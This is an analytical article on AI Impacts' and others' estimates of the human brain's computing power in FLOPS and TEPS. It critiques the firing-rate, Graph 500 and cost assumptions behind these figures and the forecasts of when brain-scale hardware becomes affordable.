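# AI Impacts' estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOPS and TEPS, and their use in dating human-level hardware

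## What is hardware as powerful as a brain, and how many FLOPS would it need?

AI Impacts is a research group that studies when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what might follow. Between 2015 and 2020, it published pages estimating how much computing hardware would match a human brain, what that hardware cost, and when it would cost no more than a human worker. In a review of AI forecasts, Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, credited much of the best recent work in the field to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano of AI Impacts.

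In April 2015 Grace (2015) asked what would happen once large computing projects could afford to match the brain's computation. At one extreme, the brain might run on simple algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI would follow almost as soon as the hardware was available. At the other, the brain might depend on algorithmic secrets that no imaginable amount of hardware could replace. Grace thought most possibilities lay between these, and inferred that the arrival of brain-scale hardware was a "disproportionately likely time" for human-level AI to appear. She deferred the question of how closely a brain resembles a computer.

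To put a date on that arrival, Grace needed an estimate of the brain's computing power and a price for hardware. Computing power is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines "human-level hardware" as machines that perform as many computations as a human brain, at no greater cost than running one. The group set the human's cost at very roughly $100 an hour.

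The cost condition in the definition matters because a supercomputer might have as many FLOPS as a brain and still cost a thousand times a person's wage. AI Impacts (2014) made the same distinction for AI itself, arguing that a machine that matches a person at any price could change how people respond to AI, but that it would replace workers only if it cost no more than a human.

### The estimates AI Impacts collected

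AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a range of 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS for the brain, drawn almost entirely from other people's work. The group states that it has "not investigated the brain's performance in FLOPS in detail" and that it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. It contributes its own estimate of roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, which it converted from TEPS, a measure of communication.

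The two ends of the range, 10¹² and 10²⁸, deserve little weight. Both appear in a table of older estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compiled in 2008 for *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The lower figure is the bottom of a range that Merkle derived from the retina in 1989. The upper figure comes from Tuszynski, who in 2006 treated the protein units of microtubules, part of the scaffolding inside cells, as bits that switch every nanosecond. Joseph Carlsmith's review of the same literature for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), lists Tuszynski's estimate as 10²¹, seven orders of magnitude lower, so 10²⁸ is a weak upper bound. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) uses a narrower range for its cost calculations, from about 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵.

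The lower of those two numbers comes from an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He reasoned from the retina, the one piece of nervous tissue whose job seemed clear enough to compare with a program. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he counts a million fibres in the optic nerve, each signalling an edge or a motion in its patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec arrived at 100 million MIPS. Grace converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS with a relation that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers, MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89, where an MFLOPS is a million FLOPS.

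The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that scaling the same retina figure by neuron count instead of size gave 10 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the size-based estimate. Carlsmith found that the factor could be anything from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signaling when an expected stimulus fails to appear.

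In 1999, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the number of connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The result depends largely on the figure of 200, which is far above the rate at which most neurons seem to fire. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the requirement for a "functional emulation of human intelligence" at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which Grace interpreted as roughly equivalent to FLOPS.

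Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) compares the brain with AI systems that could already do a narrow task about as well as people, including an image classifier, a speech recogniser and a translation model. The speech recogniser, Baidu's Deep Speech 2, needs about 10⁹ FLOPS. If the same task uses a thousandth of a human brain, the whole brain is equivalent to about 10¹² FLOPS, and a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOPS is a thousand times as powerful. In Drexler's other comparisons, such a machine is at least 10 times as powerful as the brain, and he concluded that the brain's "basic functional capacity" is below 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

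However, the fraction of the brain is a guess, and so is the claim that the program and the tissue do the same job. Carlsmith's similar calculation for vision shows how much such guesses matter. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPS to process ten images per second, the rate at which people can recognise them. Carlsmith then chose what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more computation it would take to match human performance fully. Different choices, which he calls "very made-up", gave estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS for the whole brain.

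Sandberg and Bostrom instead estimated the processing needed to emulate a brain, part by part, in real time. They multiplied the number of things to simulate by the operations each requires per time step and by the number of time steps per second. Participants at their workshop thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between the first and last rows below.

| Level of detail | What the computer simulates | FLOP per step | Steps per second | FLOPS |
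|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, about 10⁴ to a neuron | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Metabolome | 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |

These estimates are rough even for this subject. Carlsmith points out that the first row does not follow the method of the others, since multiplying 10¹⁵ connections by 10 operations and 1,000 steps would give 10¹⁹. He also suspects strong selection effects in who attended the workshop.

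### Emulating a brain and doing what it does

Most of the spread between 10¹³ and 10²⁵ FLOPS arises because the estimates have different targets. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* (2025), which announces a recent survey of the field, defines a brain emulation as a model that aims to match a brain's components and internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The computing power needed depends on that level, so Sandberg and Bostrom's full list runs from 10¹⁵ FLOPS for modelling whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for modelling the random behaviour of single molecules. Moravec and Drexler estimated only what it would take to get the brain's results by any means.

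A reader's comment under AI Impacts' page illustrates the gap between the computing power needed to emulate a system and the computing the system itself does. Emulating three large molecules and a couple of thousand surrounding ones in real time takes a very powerful computer, while an embedded processor from the early 2000s can perfectly emulate a Zilog Z80, a simple early microprocessor. This does not mean that the molecules do more meaningful computing than the Z80.

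So unless the fine detail matters for what the brain achieves, a high emulation figure is no evidence that a machine needs that much computing power to think as well as a person. The functional figures may be too low, because they can leave out work that the tissue does and the program does not.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's question is functional, although most of his evidence comes from the brain's parts. He asked how many FLOPS would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software, and he consulted more than 30 experts. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the problem to judging whether one has enough bricks to build a bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge may show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but it won't reveal the smallest number that would,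 and there is no obvious sense in which some number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel.

Carlsmith used four methods. The "mechanistic" method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. The "functional" method scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did. The "limit" method combines the brain's power supply of about 20 watts with the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, which allows about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary floating-point operations per second. This is not a strict ceiling, because the brain need not work by operations of that kind. The "communication" method infers computing capacity from how fast the brain moves information. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly, and one of his examples was AI Impacts' TEPS figure, which he had not vetted.

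He put most weight on the mechanistic method. Its argument is that whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others, so a model that gets the signals right can omit the rest. The main signal is the spike, an electrical pulse that a neuron sends along its axon to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. Carlsmith's unit is a "spike through synapse", one spike arriving at one synapse:

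- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second
- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS

A single FLOP can be enough for one event because, in the simplest model, a spike's effect is an addition that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. The factor of 100 allows for complications. Carlsmith also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOPS per neuron for computing whether it fires, which over 10¹¹ neurons gives the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thought learning would plausibly fit within that range too, and that slower or less precise signals, such as diffusing chemicals, would not add much.

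The low estimate of the firing rate is based largely on energy use. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At Carlsmith's rates, Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ connections would produce 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ events per second instead of 10¹⁶, so much of their disagreement is about firing rates, which can be measured.

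Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He found the reasons for going below his range (noise and redundancy among neurons, and the constraints under which they evolved) stronger than the reasons for going above it. He acknowledged that neuroscientists cannot yet measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal, and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower numbers.

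### A different neuron, a different forecast

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ FLOPS. He objected that Kurzweil's method of multiplying synapses by firing rates treats a neuron as a simple adder. Experiments had shown that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, produce spikes of their own. Dettmers therefore modelled each neuron as something like a small convolutional network, the kind of program that recognises images by sliding filters across them. He gave each granule cell in the cerebellum a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 values (branches, dendrites and time steps), and each of the much larger Purkinje cells a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5.

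Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain by about 2020 and strong AI by about 2030. Dettmers thought a technological singularity (runaway progress driven by machines cleverer than people) was unlikely this century, based on his own figure and his doubts about how fast practical supercomputing would grow.

Dettmers's total depends heavily on his choice to model neurons with convolution. He acknowledges that a technique that needs far less computation reproduces the activity of real neurons accurately enough, but he prefers convolution because a network built that way can learn. This is a reason to build a machine that way, but it doesn't show that the brain's abilities require 10²¹ FLOPS, so "lower bound" is the wrong name for the result. The underlying disagreement is about evolution. Dettmers argues that natural selection, working under a tight limit on calories, must have made the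 brain extremely efficient, so it is naive to hope to manage with less computation. Carlsmith thinks that the same limit, together with evolution's inability to redesign from scratch, leaves room for improvement.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This gives 10²⁴ FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶ from within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and calls the brain-equivalent "a deliberately rough yardstick". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) derives its own, higher estimates from a model of the brain. One method gives between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and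 another, which starts from an assumed storage capacity and 64-bit numbers, gives 6.2 × 10¹⁸.

### Whether FLOPS is the right unit

Those 64-bit numbers are open to an objection that applies to every figure so far. The commenter on AI Impacts' page who brought up the Z80 calls FLOPS a "meaningless measurement" for a brain, because the unit has no clear meaning until the precision of the numbers is specified, it describes one component of a processor, and the brain does not do floating-point arithmetic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) raises a related worry about counting minds by basic operations, which is that we need some sense of what the different numbers mean.

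Carlsmith reasonably guesses that 8-bit operations would be precise enough, where a standard FLOP uses 32 bits, because the studies he cites put the information in a synapse's strength or a neuron's voltage at a few bits, up to about 7. Sparse activity is harder to deal with. Most synapses are idle at any given moment, and Carlsmith's estimate counts no operations for idle ones. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each update would take one or more operations. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem for present-day chips, not a requirement of the brain's tasks.

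He responds to the objection that brains do no floating-point arithmetic by saying that his estimates never assumed they did. He claims that some number of FLOPS would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, which could be true however the brain performs them, just as some number of bricks could be enough to build a bridge even if the existing one is steel.

The reply works only for a budget of arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and data-transfer speed, though he concedes that these are often the real bottleneck in brain modelling. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program regenerated them at every time step.

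## How did AI Impacts measure the brain in TEPS, and does the measure hold up?

AI Impacts measured the movement of data, which Carlsmith's estimate leaves out. The group's *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates that spikes cross the brain's synapses between 18 trillion and 640 trillion times per second. It compares this rate with how fast a supercomputer can follow the links of a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). That speed is measured in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The group knew of no earlier estimate of the brain's total communication.

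### The Graph 500 benchmark

TEPS scores come from the Graph 500, a list that has ranked computers since 2010 by how fast they search a very large graph. It complements the Top 500, which ranks supercomputers by FLOPS. Bader, Berry and colleagues (2010), in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, set out the test. The computer has to:

1. Generate a random list of edges, 16 for every node, and shuffle it so that neighbouring nodes do not sit near each other in memory.
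2. Build a graph from the list, in any format.
3. Pick 64 starting nodes at random.
4. Run a breadth-first search from each starting node in turn. The search finds the node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, and records the "parent" from which it reached each node.
5. Check each result, then divide the number of edges in the part of the graph it searched by the time the search took.

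The TEPS score is the number of edges traversed divided by the time taken, counting only the search itself. The search involves almost no arithmetic. The machine looks up a node, checks whether the search has already reached it, and moves on, so it spends most of its time fetching data from scattered places in memory or from other processors.

In November 2014, Sequoia, an IBM supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held the record with 23.75 trillion TEPS. Its graph had 2⁴¹ nodes (about 2.2 trillion) and therefore about 35 trillion edges. At that speed, a machine can traverse them all in about a second and a half.

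### Why measure communication?

AI Impacts argued that moving data often limits large computers more than arithmetic does. As a machine grows, the number of connections it needs for fast communication rises faster than the number of processors. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites supporting energy figures from a review by Dally and colleagues, in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. Grace (2015) wrote in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* that if the brain has the same bottleneck, it is especially important to know when computers will match the brain at communication, and not just at the easier parts of being a computer.

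Measuring the brain in TEPS was also more practical. Nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, so it is unclear what to count as an operation. Spikes, which carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, are much easier to count.

The claim that communication is a bottleneck for the brain itself rests largely on the resources the brain devotes to it. AI Impacts estimated that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy, and had the impression that axons and other communicating parts make up much of its mass. The group reasoned that evolution would have put those resources elsewhere unless extra communication was very valuable.

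The 10% figure comes from *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003), an energy budget for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Lennie attributed 13% of the cortex's energy to restoring the balance of ions after spikes, and about a third of the energy of a spike to its travel along the axon, so sending spikes down axons takes only about 4% of the total. AI Impacts reached 10% by applying roughly the same share to the energy that keeps resting neurons electrically charged, which is another 28% of the total. If anything, this estimate is low, because Lennie's measurements of length and diameter imply that axons have about three quarters of a neuron's membrane. If the resting energy is proportional to membrane area, axons use about a quarter of the cortex's energy.

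Later energy budgets attribute the largest share of energy use to synapses. Carlsmith cites a 2012 estimate by Howarth and colleagues that synaptic processes use 44% of the cortex's energy, action potentials (spikes) 16% and resting potentials 15%. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* confirms that estimates for the mammalian cortex commonly rank synaptic transmission above spikes. Whether this helps AI Impacts depends on whether synaptic activity counts as communication or computation. A synapse delivers a message, but it also weights the message before the receiving neuron adds it up, and in most models of the brain that weighting is the computation.

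So the energy budgets show that signalling takes a lot of energy, but not that it limits the brain more than computation does. An efficient brain would divide its energy between the two so that a little more for either would bring the same benefit. AI Impacts also conceded that a computer with a different architecture might have a different bottleneck even if it performed as well as a brain.

### From energy to firing rates

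To estimate the brain's TEPS, AI Impacts needed the number of synapses, which it put at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, and the rate at which spikes cross them. Grace wrote that this rate had been "too hard to discover", so the group used the rate at which neurons fire instead.

AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) takes this rate from Lennie, who worked out how many spikes the cortex can afford. His unit of energy is the molecule ATP, which cells use as fuel:

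- Brain scans of glucose use imply that the cortex consumes 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.
- About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, drives the pumps that keep ions in balance.
- Resting potentials take 1.3 × 10²¹ of that half, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
- A spike costs the pumps 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons.

3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ (60 seconds × 2.2 × 10⁹ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron

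The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either greatly changes the estimated spike rate. Lennie calculated that if the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30. When he changed several assumptions together to lower the energy used per spike, he got 0.94. AI Impacts had little confidence in how Lennie scaled up the energy per spike from rats, but thought it unlikely that his rate was too low by more than about a factor of ten.

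AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends the estimate to the whole brain. It assumes that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume multiplied by its firing rate. With 80% of the brain's volume and 44% of its energy in the cortex, the average rate for the brain is:

0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44 = 0.29 spikes per second

Replacing 0.16 with 1, as a high estimate for the cortex, gives 1.82.

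This step mistakenly combines figures based on different cortex sizes. The 44% is Lennie's figure, calculated for a cortex that makes up about 37% of the brain's weight. The 80% comes from another source's measurement of a single brain, which found a cortex about twice as large. Replacing 0.8 with 0.37 lowers the two results to 0.13 and 0.84. The assumption of proportionality is doubtful too, because in Lennie's budget most of the cortex's energy use does not depend on how often neurons fire.

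AI Impacts rounded its range to between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, which is wide enough to allow for the mistake. Electrode recordings also gave the range some support. Recordings from the visual areas of cats and macaques showed averages of roughly 3 to 18 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which may be 90% of the total. Dividing by ten to correct for this gives 0.3 to 1.8. The group called both lines of reasoning "relatively weak".

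Multiplying the two ranges gives the estimate:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

Grace concluded that the brain was somewhere between as powerful as Sequoia and thirty times as powerful.

### Neurons and synapses do not fire at the same rate

Using the average firing rate of neurons in place of the average for synapses matters more than the rounding. A neuron with 10,000 synapses adds far more to the total than an equally active neuron with ten, so the two averages are equal only if neurons with many synapses fire as often as neurons with few. AI Impacts noted the problem and assumed that the two averages were similar.

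Lennie estimates that a cortical neuron has about 17,500 synapses, while AI Impacts' totals imply 1,800 to 3,200 for the average neuron in the brain. These figures suggest that most synapses are in the cortex, which would make the cortical firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second a better multiplier than an average over the whole brain. Using that rate gives 29 to 51 trillion TEPS, near the bottom of the published range. Lennie also assumed that half the spikes that reach a synapse fail to release any transmitter. Leaving out these failures would halve the estimate to about 14 to 26 trillion TEPS, roughly Sequoia's score.

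The top of the range looks too high on the same evidence. It requires 2 spikes per second at the average synapse, and Lennie's energy budget rules out even 1.8. However, the number of synapses is less certain than the range suggests. Lennie's figure for synapse density implies 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex alone, more than AI Impacts allowed for the entire brain.

### Is a spike like an edge traversal?

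AI Impacts assumed that following one edge is enough to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse. This could fail if a spike carried much more information, for instance in its exact timing. One of the page's authors expected this to make a difference of less than a factor of two, because doubling the number of moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit to the message. Carlsmith reports Paul Christiano's estimate that a spike carries about 10 bits. The benchmark allots at least 48 bits to each node's label, so following an edge moves more data than that. But a simulated spike also needs a multiplication or an addition when it arrives, while a search only has to check whether it has already visited a node.

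The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons. AI Impacts acknowledged that this might make the figure too low, but thought that nearly all long-distance communication runs between neurons. Carlsmith suggests that communication within dendrites is important too, though over very short distances communication becomes hard to distinguish from computation.

The graphs also differ in shape. A node in the benchmark has 32 connections on average, and a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts thought this mattered little, because the time for a breadth-first search depends mainly on the number of edges. Ten linked nodes with ten connections each behave much like one node with about ninety. The group expected the computation needed for each traversal to rise only with the logarithm of the number of edges, and pointed out that a brain with many local connections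 should be easier to handle than a random graph.

The argument is reasonable for speed but leaves out storage. Sequoia's graph had more nodes than the brain has neurons, but the brain has five to nine times as many edges (synapses). Bader and colleagues allow 16 bytes per edge in their larger format, so the brain's synapses would take up 2.9 to 5.1 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The benchmark's largest standard size, "huge", takes up 1.1 petabytes.

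Another difference, which AI Impacts did not discuss, is timing. A breadth-first search crosses the graph in a few very large steps, because most nodes are only a few links apart. A brain simulation that advances one millisecond at a time may have to exchange spikes 1,000 times per second of brain activity, and the processors must wait for each other at every exchange. Bader and colleagues state that measuring synchronization "is not a primary goal" of the benchmark. A machine could therefore have enough TEPS to match a brain and still simulate it slowly.

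### Credit for edges nobody inspected

AI Impacts described the benchmark as "requiring propagating information across every edge of the graph", but the rules do not require this. Bader and colleagues accept any search algorithm that gives a correct answer, and the score counts every edge in the part of the graph that the search reached, whether or not the program examined it.

Fast programs take advantage of this. In *Distributed-Memory Breadth-First Search on Massive Graphs* (2017), Buluç, Beamer and colleagues explain that most checks in an ordinary search are wasted because the node at the other end has already been found. They therefore reverse the search in its middle stages. The program checks the neighbours of each unreached node until it finds one that was reached in the previous step. That neighbour is a valid parent, so the program can skip the node's remaining edges.

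A brain simulation has to process every spike that arrives at a neuron, because each one can change the neuron's voltage. A finished search needs only one parent for each node, although the graph has 16 edges per node, so in the extreme case a program's score could include 16 times as many edges as it needed. If Sequoia's record had been inflated that much, the machine would really have handled about 1.5 trillion edges per second, and the brain would have been 12 to 430 times as powerful as Sequoia.

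The true inflation must be smaller, since even a good program makes some failed checks. But Sequoia's 2014 run may well have used the shortcut. Buluç and colleagues report that one team wrote a search program for Blue Gene/Q, Sequoia's model of computer, and later added the shortcut to it. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* also notes that Sequoia had scored lower in June 2012, and suggests that people had since developed better software for the problem. Better software for breadth-first search raises a machine's score without making it any better at simulating a brain.

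### Converting TEPS to FLOPS

AI Impacts converted its result from TEPS to FLOPS to compare it with other estimates. It took the eight highest-ranked computers on the Graph 500, looked up their FLOPS in the Top 500, and scaled the FLOPS down for machines that had used only some of their processor cores in the graph test. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, for example, had used only 6% of its cores. Performance across the eight machines ranged from about 1 to 2 billion TEPS (GTEPS) per trillion FLOPS (TFLOPS), with a mean of 1.7 and a median of 1.9.

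Dividing the brain's TEPS by this ratio gives 0.9 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The group cites the mean ratio of 1.7, but its result matches the median of 1.9. Using the mean would give about 1.1 to 38 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, a trivial change compared with the other uncertainties.

A more serious problem is that the eight computers are not independent evidence, because IBM's Blue Gene/Q machines dominated the top of the list. The ratio therefore partly reflects one company's design. It also depends on the search software of the time. Carlsmith notes that computers' balance between communication and computation has changed over the years. AI Impacts had no evidence that brains have the same balance as a 2014 supercomputer.

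The conversion in effect allows 500 to 600 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, while Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100. The two estimates agree fairly well on the number of spikes. AI Impacts' figure is higher mainly because supercomputers of the period could do a lot of arithmetic for each edge they could follow, which is a property of supercomputers rather than of the brain.

### Carlsmith on the communication method

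The simplest argument behind Carlsmith's communication method is that if two machines are about equally good at one important thing, the best guess is that they are about equally good at another. He compares this to inferring that if Bob's cheesecake crusts are as good as Maria's, his fillings probably are too.

He applies the idea to Christiano's estimates and compares the brain with the V100, a graphics processor that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOPS:

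| | V100 | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication, bytes per second | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| Long-distance communication, bytes per second | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| Memory | 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, perhaps a byte each |

The V100 is ahead of the brain on both kinds of communication, which suggests that the brain needs 10¹⁴ FLOPS or less, while AI Impacts' form of the method gives 10¹⁶ or more. But matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which would raise the V100-based estimate by the same factor.

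Carlsmith put little weight on any of these figures. He was concerned that the best balance between communication and computation varies by task and has shifted as computers have developed, and that evolution and engineers work under different constraints. He still thought the approach was worth pursuing, perhaps with an explicit model of how much a machine gains from extra communication compared with extra computation.

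### What happens in a large simulation

Large simulations of spiking neurons offer a practical test of whether communication is the right thing to measure. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a network of 15 billion neurons on 1,000 graphics processors. Each neuron had 100 input synapses and fired 7.6 times per second on average. That is about 11 trillion spikes through synapses per second, not far below AI Impacts' minimum of 18 trillion for the brain. However, the network had only 1.5 trillion synapses, less than 1% of the brain's. Its total came close to the minimum because its neurons fired far more often than Lennie thought the cortex had the energy to sustain.

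Communication between processors constrained the simulation. The researchers used an algorithm to decide which neurons should share a processor, and found that balancing computation against communication in this way made the simulation more efficient. An earlier paper on the project, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), describes what happened when the team raised the number of inputs per neuron from 100 to 1,000 in a smaller network of 1.5 billion neurons. The extra synapses needed more memory, so the team also had to increase the number of processors from 100 to 1,000. With more processors, there was more traffic between them and communication took longer. The amount of arithmetic also grew, because each neuron had more spikes to add up.

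The team estimated that it could reach 5,000 inputs per neuron if it tolerated low efficiency. That is more than the average neuron receives in AI Impacts' estimate, but with 1.5 billion neurons it comes to 7.5 trillion synapses, or 2% to 4% of the brain's. These results support AI Impacts' view that communication becomes a problem at this scale. They also show that the network is spread over so many processors because its synapses have to be stored, and a TEPS score does not measure how many synapses a machine can store.

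## How did the estimates become dates, and were the dates right?

AI Impacts turned its estimates into dates in three steps. It multiplied its estimate of the brain's computing power by the price of computing to get the hourly cost of hardware that could match the brain. It compared that cost with $100, its rough figure for an hour of a person's work. Then it calculated how long the cost would take to fall to $100. If the hardware costs P dollars an hour and prices fall tenfold every n years, the wait is n × log₁₀(P ÷ 100) years.

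### The forecast from TEPS

For the price of TEPS, AI Impacts used Sequoia and assumed that the machine would last five years:

- $250 million ÷ 43,830 hours = $5,704 an hour for hardware
- 7,890 kilowatts × $0.05 per kilowatt-hour = $395 an hour for electricity
- ($5,704 + $395) ÷ 23,751 GTEPS = $0.26 per GTEPS-hour

Hardware matching the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would therefore cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, or $200 million to $7 billion to buy outright. These hourly costs are 47 and 1,700 times the $100 target. If prices fall tenfold every four years, they will reach the target in 4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 7 years at the low end and 4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 13 years at the high end. In May 2015, Grace gave the range as seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029.

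AI Impacts looked for the prices of the top eight machines on the Graph 500 list and found only five, mostly from secondhand sources. After adjusting for machines that had used only some of their cores, it got prices from $0.09 per GTEPS-hour for Mira, a smaller relative of Sequoia, to $1.13 for Japan's K computer. Mira's low figure relied on a price of $50 million that an unknown source had projected before the purchase. Mira's owner paid for it out of a $180 million grant, and if most of the grant went on Mira, its TEPS cost more than Sequoia's. AI Impacts reasonably preferred Sequoia's price, which came from the laboratory that bought the machine. An iPad 3 near the bottom of the list also worked out at $0.26 per GTEPS-hour.

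Errors of this size don't move the date much. If prices fall tenfold every four years, a price that is wrong by a factor of three shifts the forecast by about two years. Including staff, buildings and software could delay the date a little more. AI Impacts found one presentation in which the full cost of a large supercomputer was over five times its hardware cost, which would add nearly three years, but the group doubted that the figure applied to running AI.

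The four-year rate is a bigger problem, because nobody had observed it for TEPS, and Grace called it a "fairly wild guess". The top Graph 500 score had risen by 3.5 orders of magnitude in two years and then flattened, which a Graph 500 presentation attributed to "maturation of the benchmark". AI Impacts used the FLOPS trend instead. FLOPS per dollar had grown tenfold roughly every four years for a quarter of a century, and the ratio of TEPS to FLOPS was similar across the eight top machines, so the group assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow at the same rate. But a similar ratio among machines of the same period doesn't show that the ratio stays steady over time.

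The forecast also depended on computers becoming more energy-efficient. At Sequoia's efficiency, the electricity needed to match the brain's TEPS would cost about $300 to $10,600 an hour, which would have missed the target even if the hardware were free.

### The forecasts from FLOPS

A month earlier, Grace had made the same calculation with other people's estimates of the brain's computing power in FLOPS. She put the price of hardware at about $3 per billion FLOPS, or roughly 10⁻¹³ dollars per FLOPS per hour of use.

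| Estimate of the brain | FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Each tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds four years to the date, so the spread of almost half a century comes entirely from disagreement about how much computing power the brain has. The TEPS forecast was later than the dates for Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, but close to them compared with the full spread.

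Moravec himself expected suitable computers in the 2020s, not in 2009. His hardware prices roughly matched Grace's, but they disagreed about what counts as affordable. Moravec thought nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any person could do, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace replied that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, while its work would be worth at least several hundred times more. She thought someone would build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker is worth about that much. This thousandfold difference in acceptable price moves the date by twelve years.

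Sandberg and Bostrom had also asked when $1 million would buy enough hardware for an emulation. Their dates ran from 2019 to 2044 if they extrapolated from supercomputers, and from 2042 to 2087 if they used ordinary computers. Changing the price series moved the dates about as much as changing the brain estimate by several orders of magnitude.

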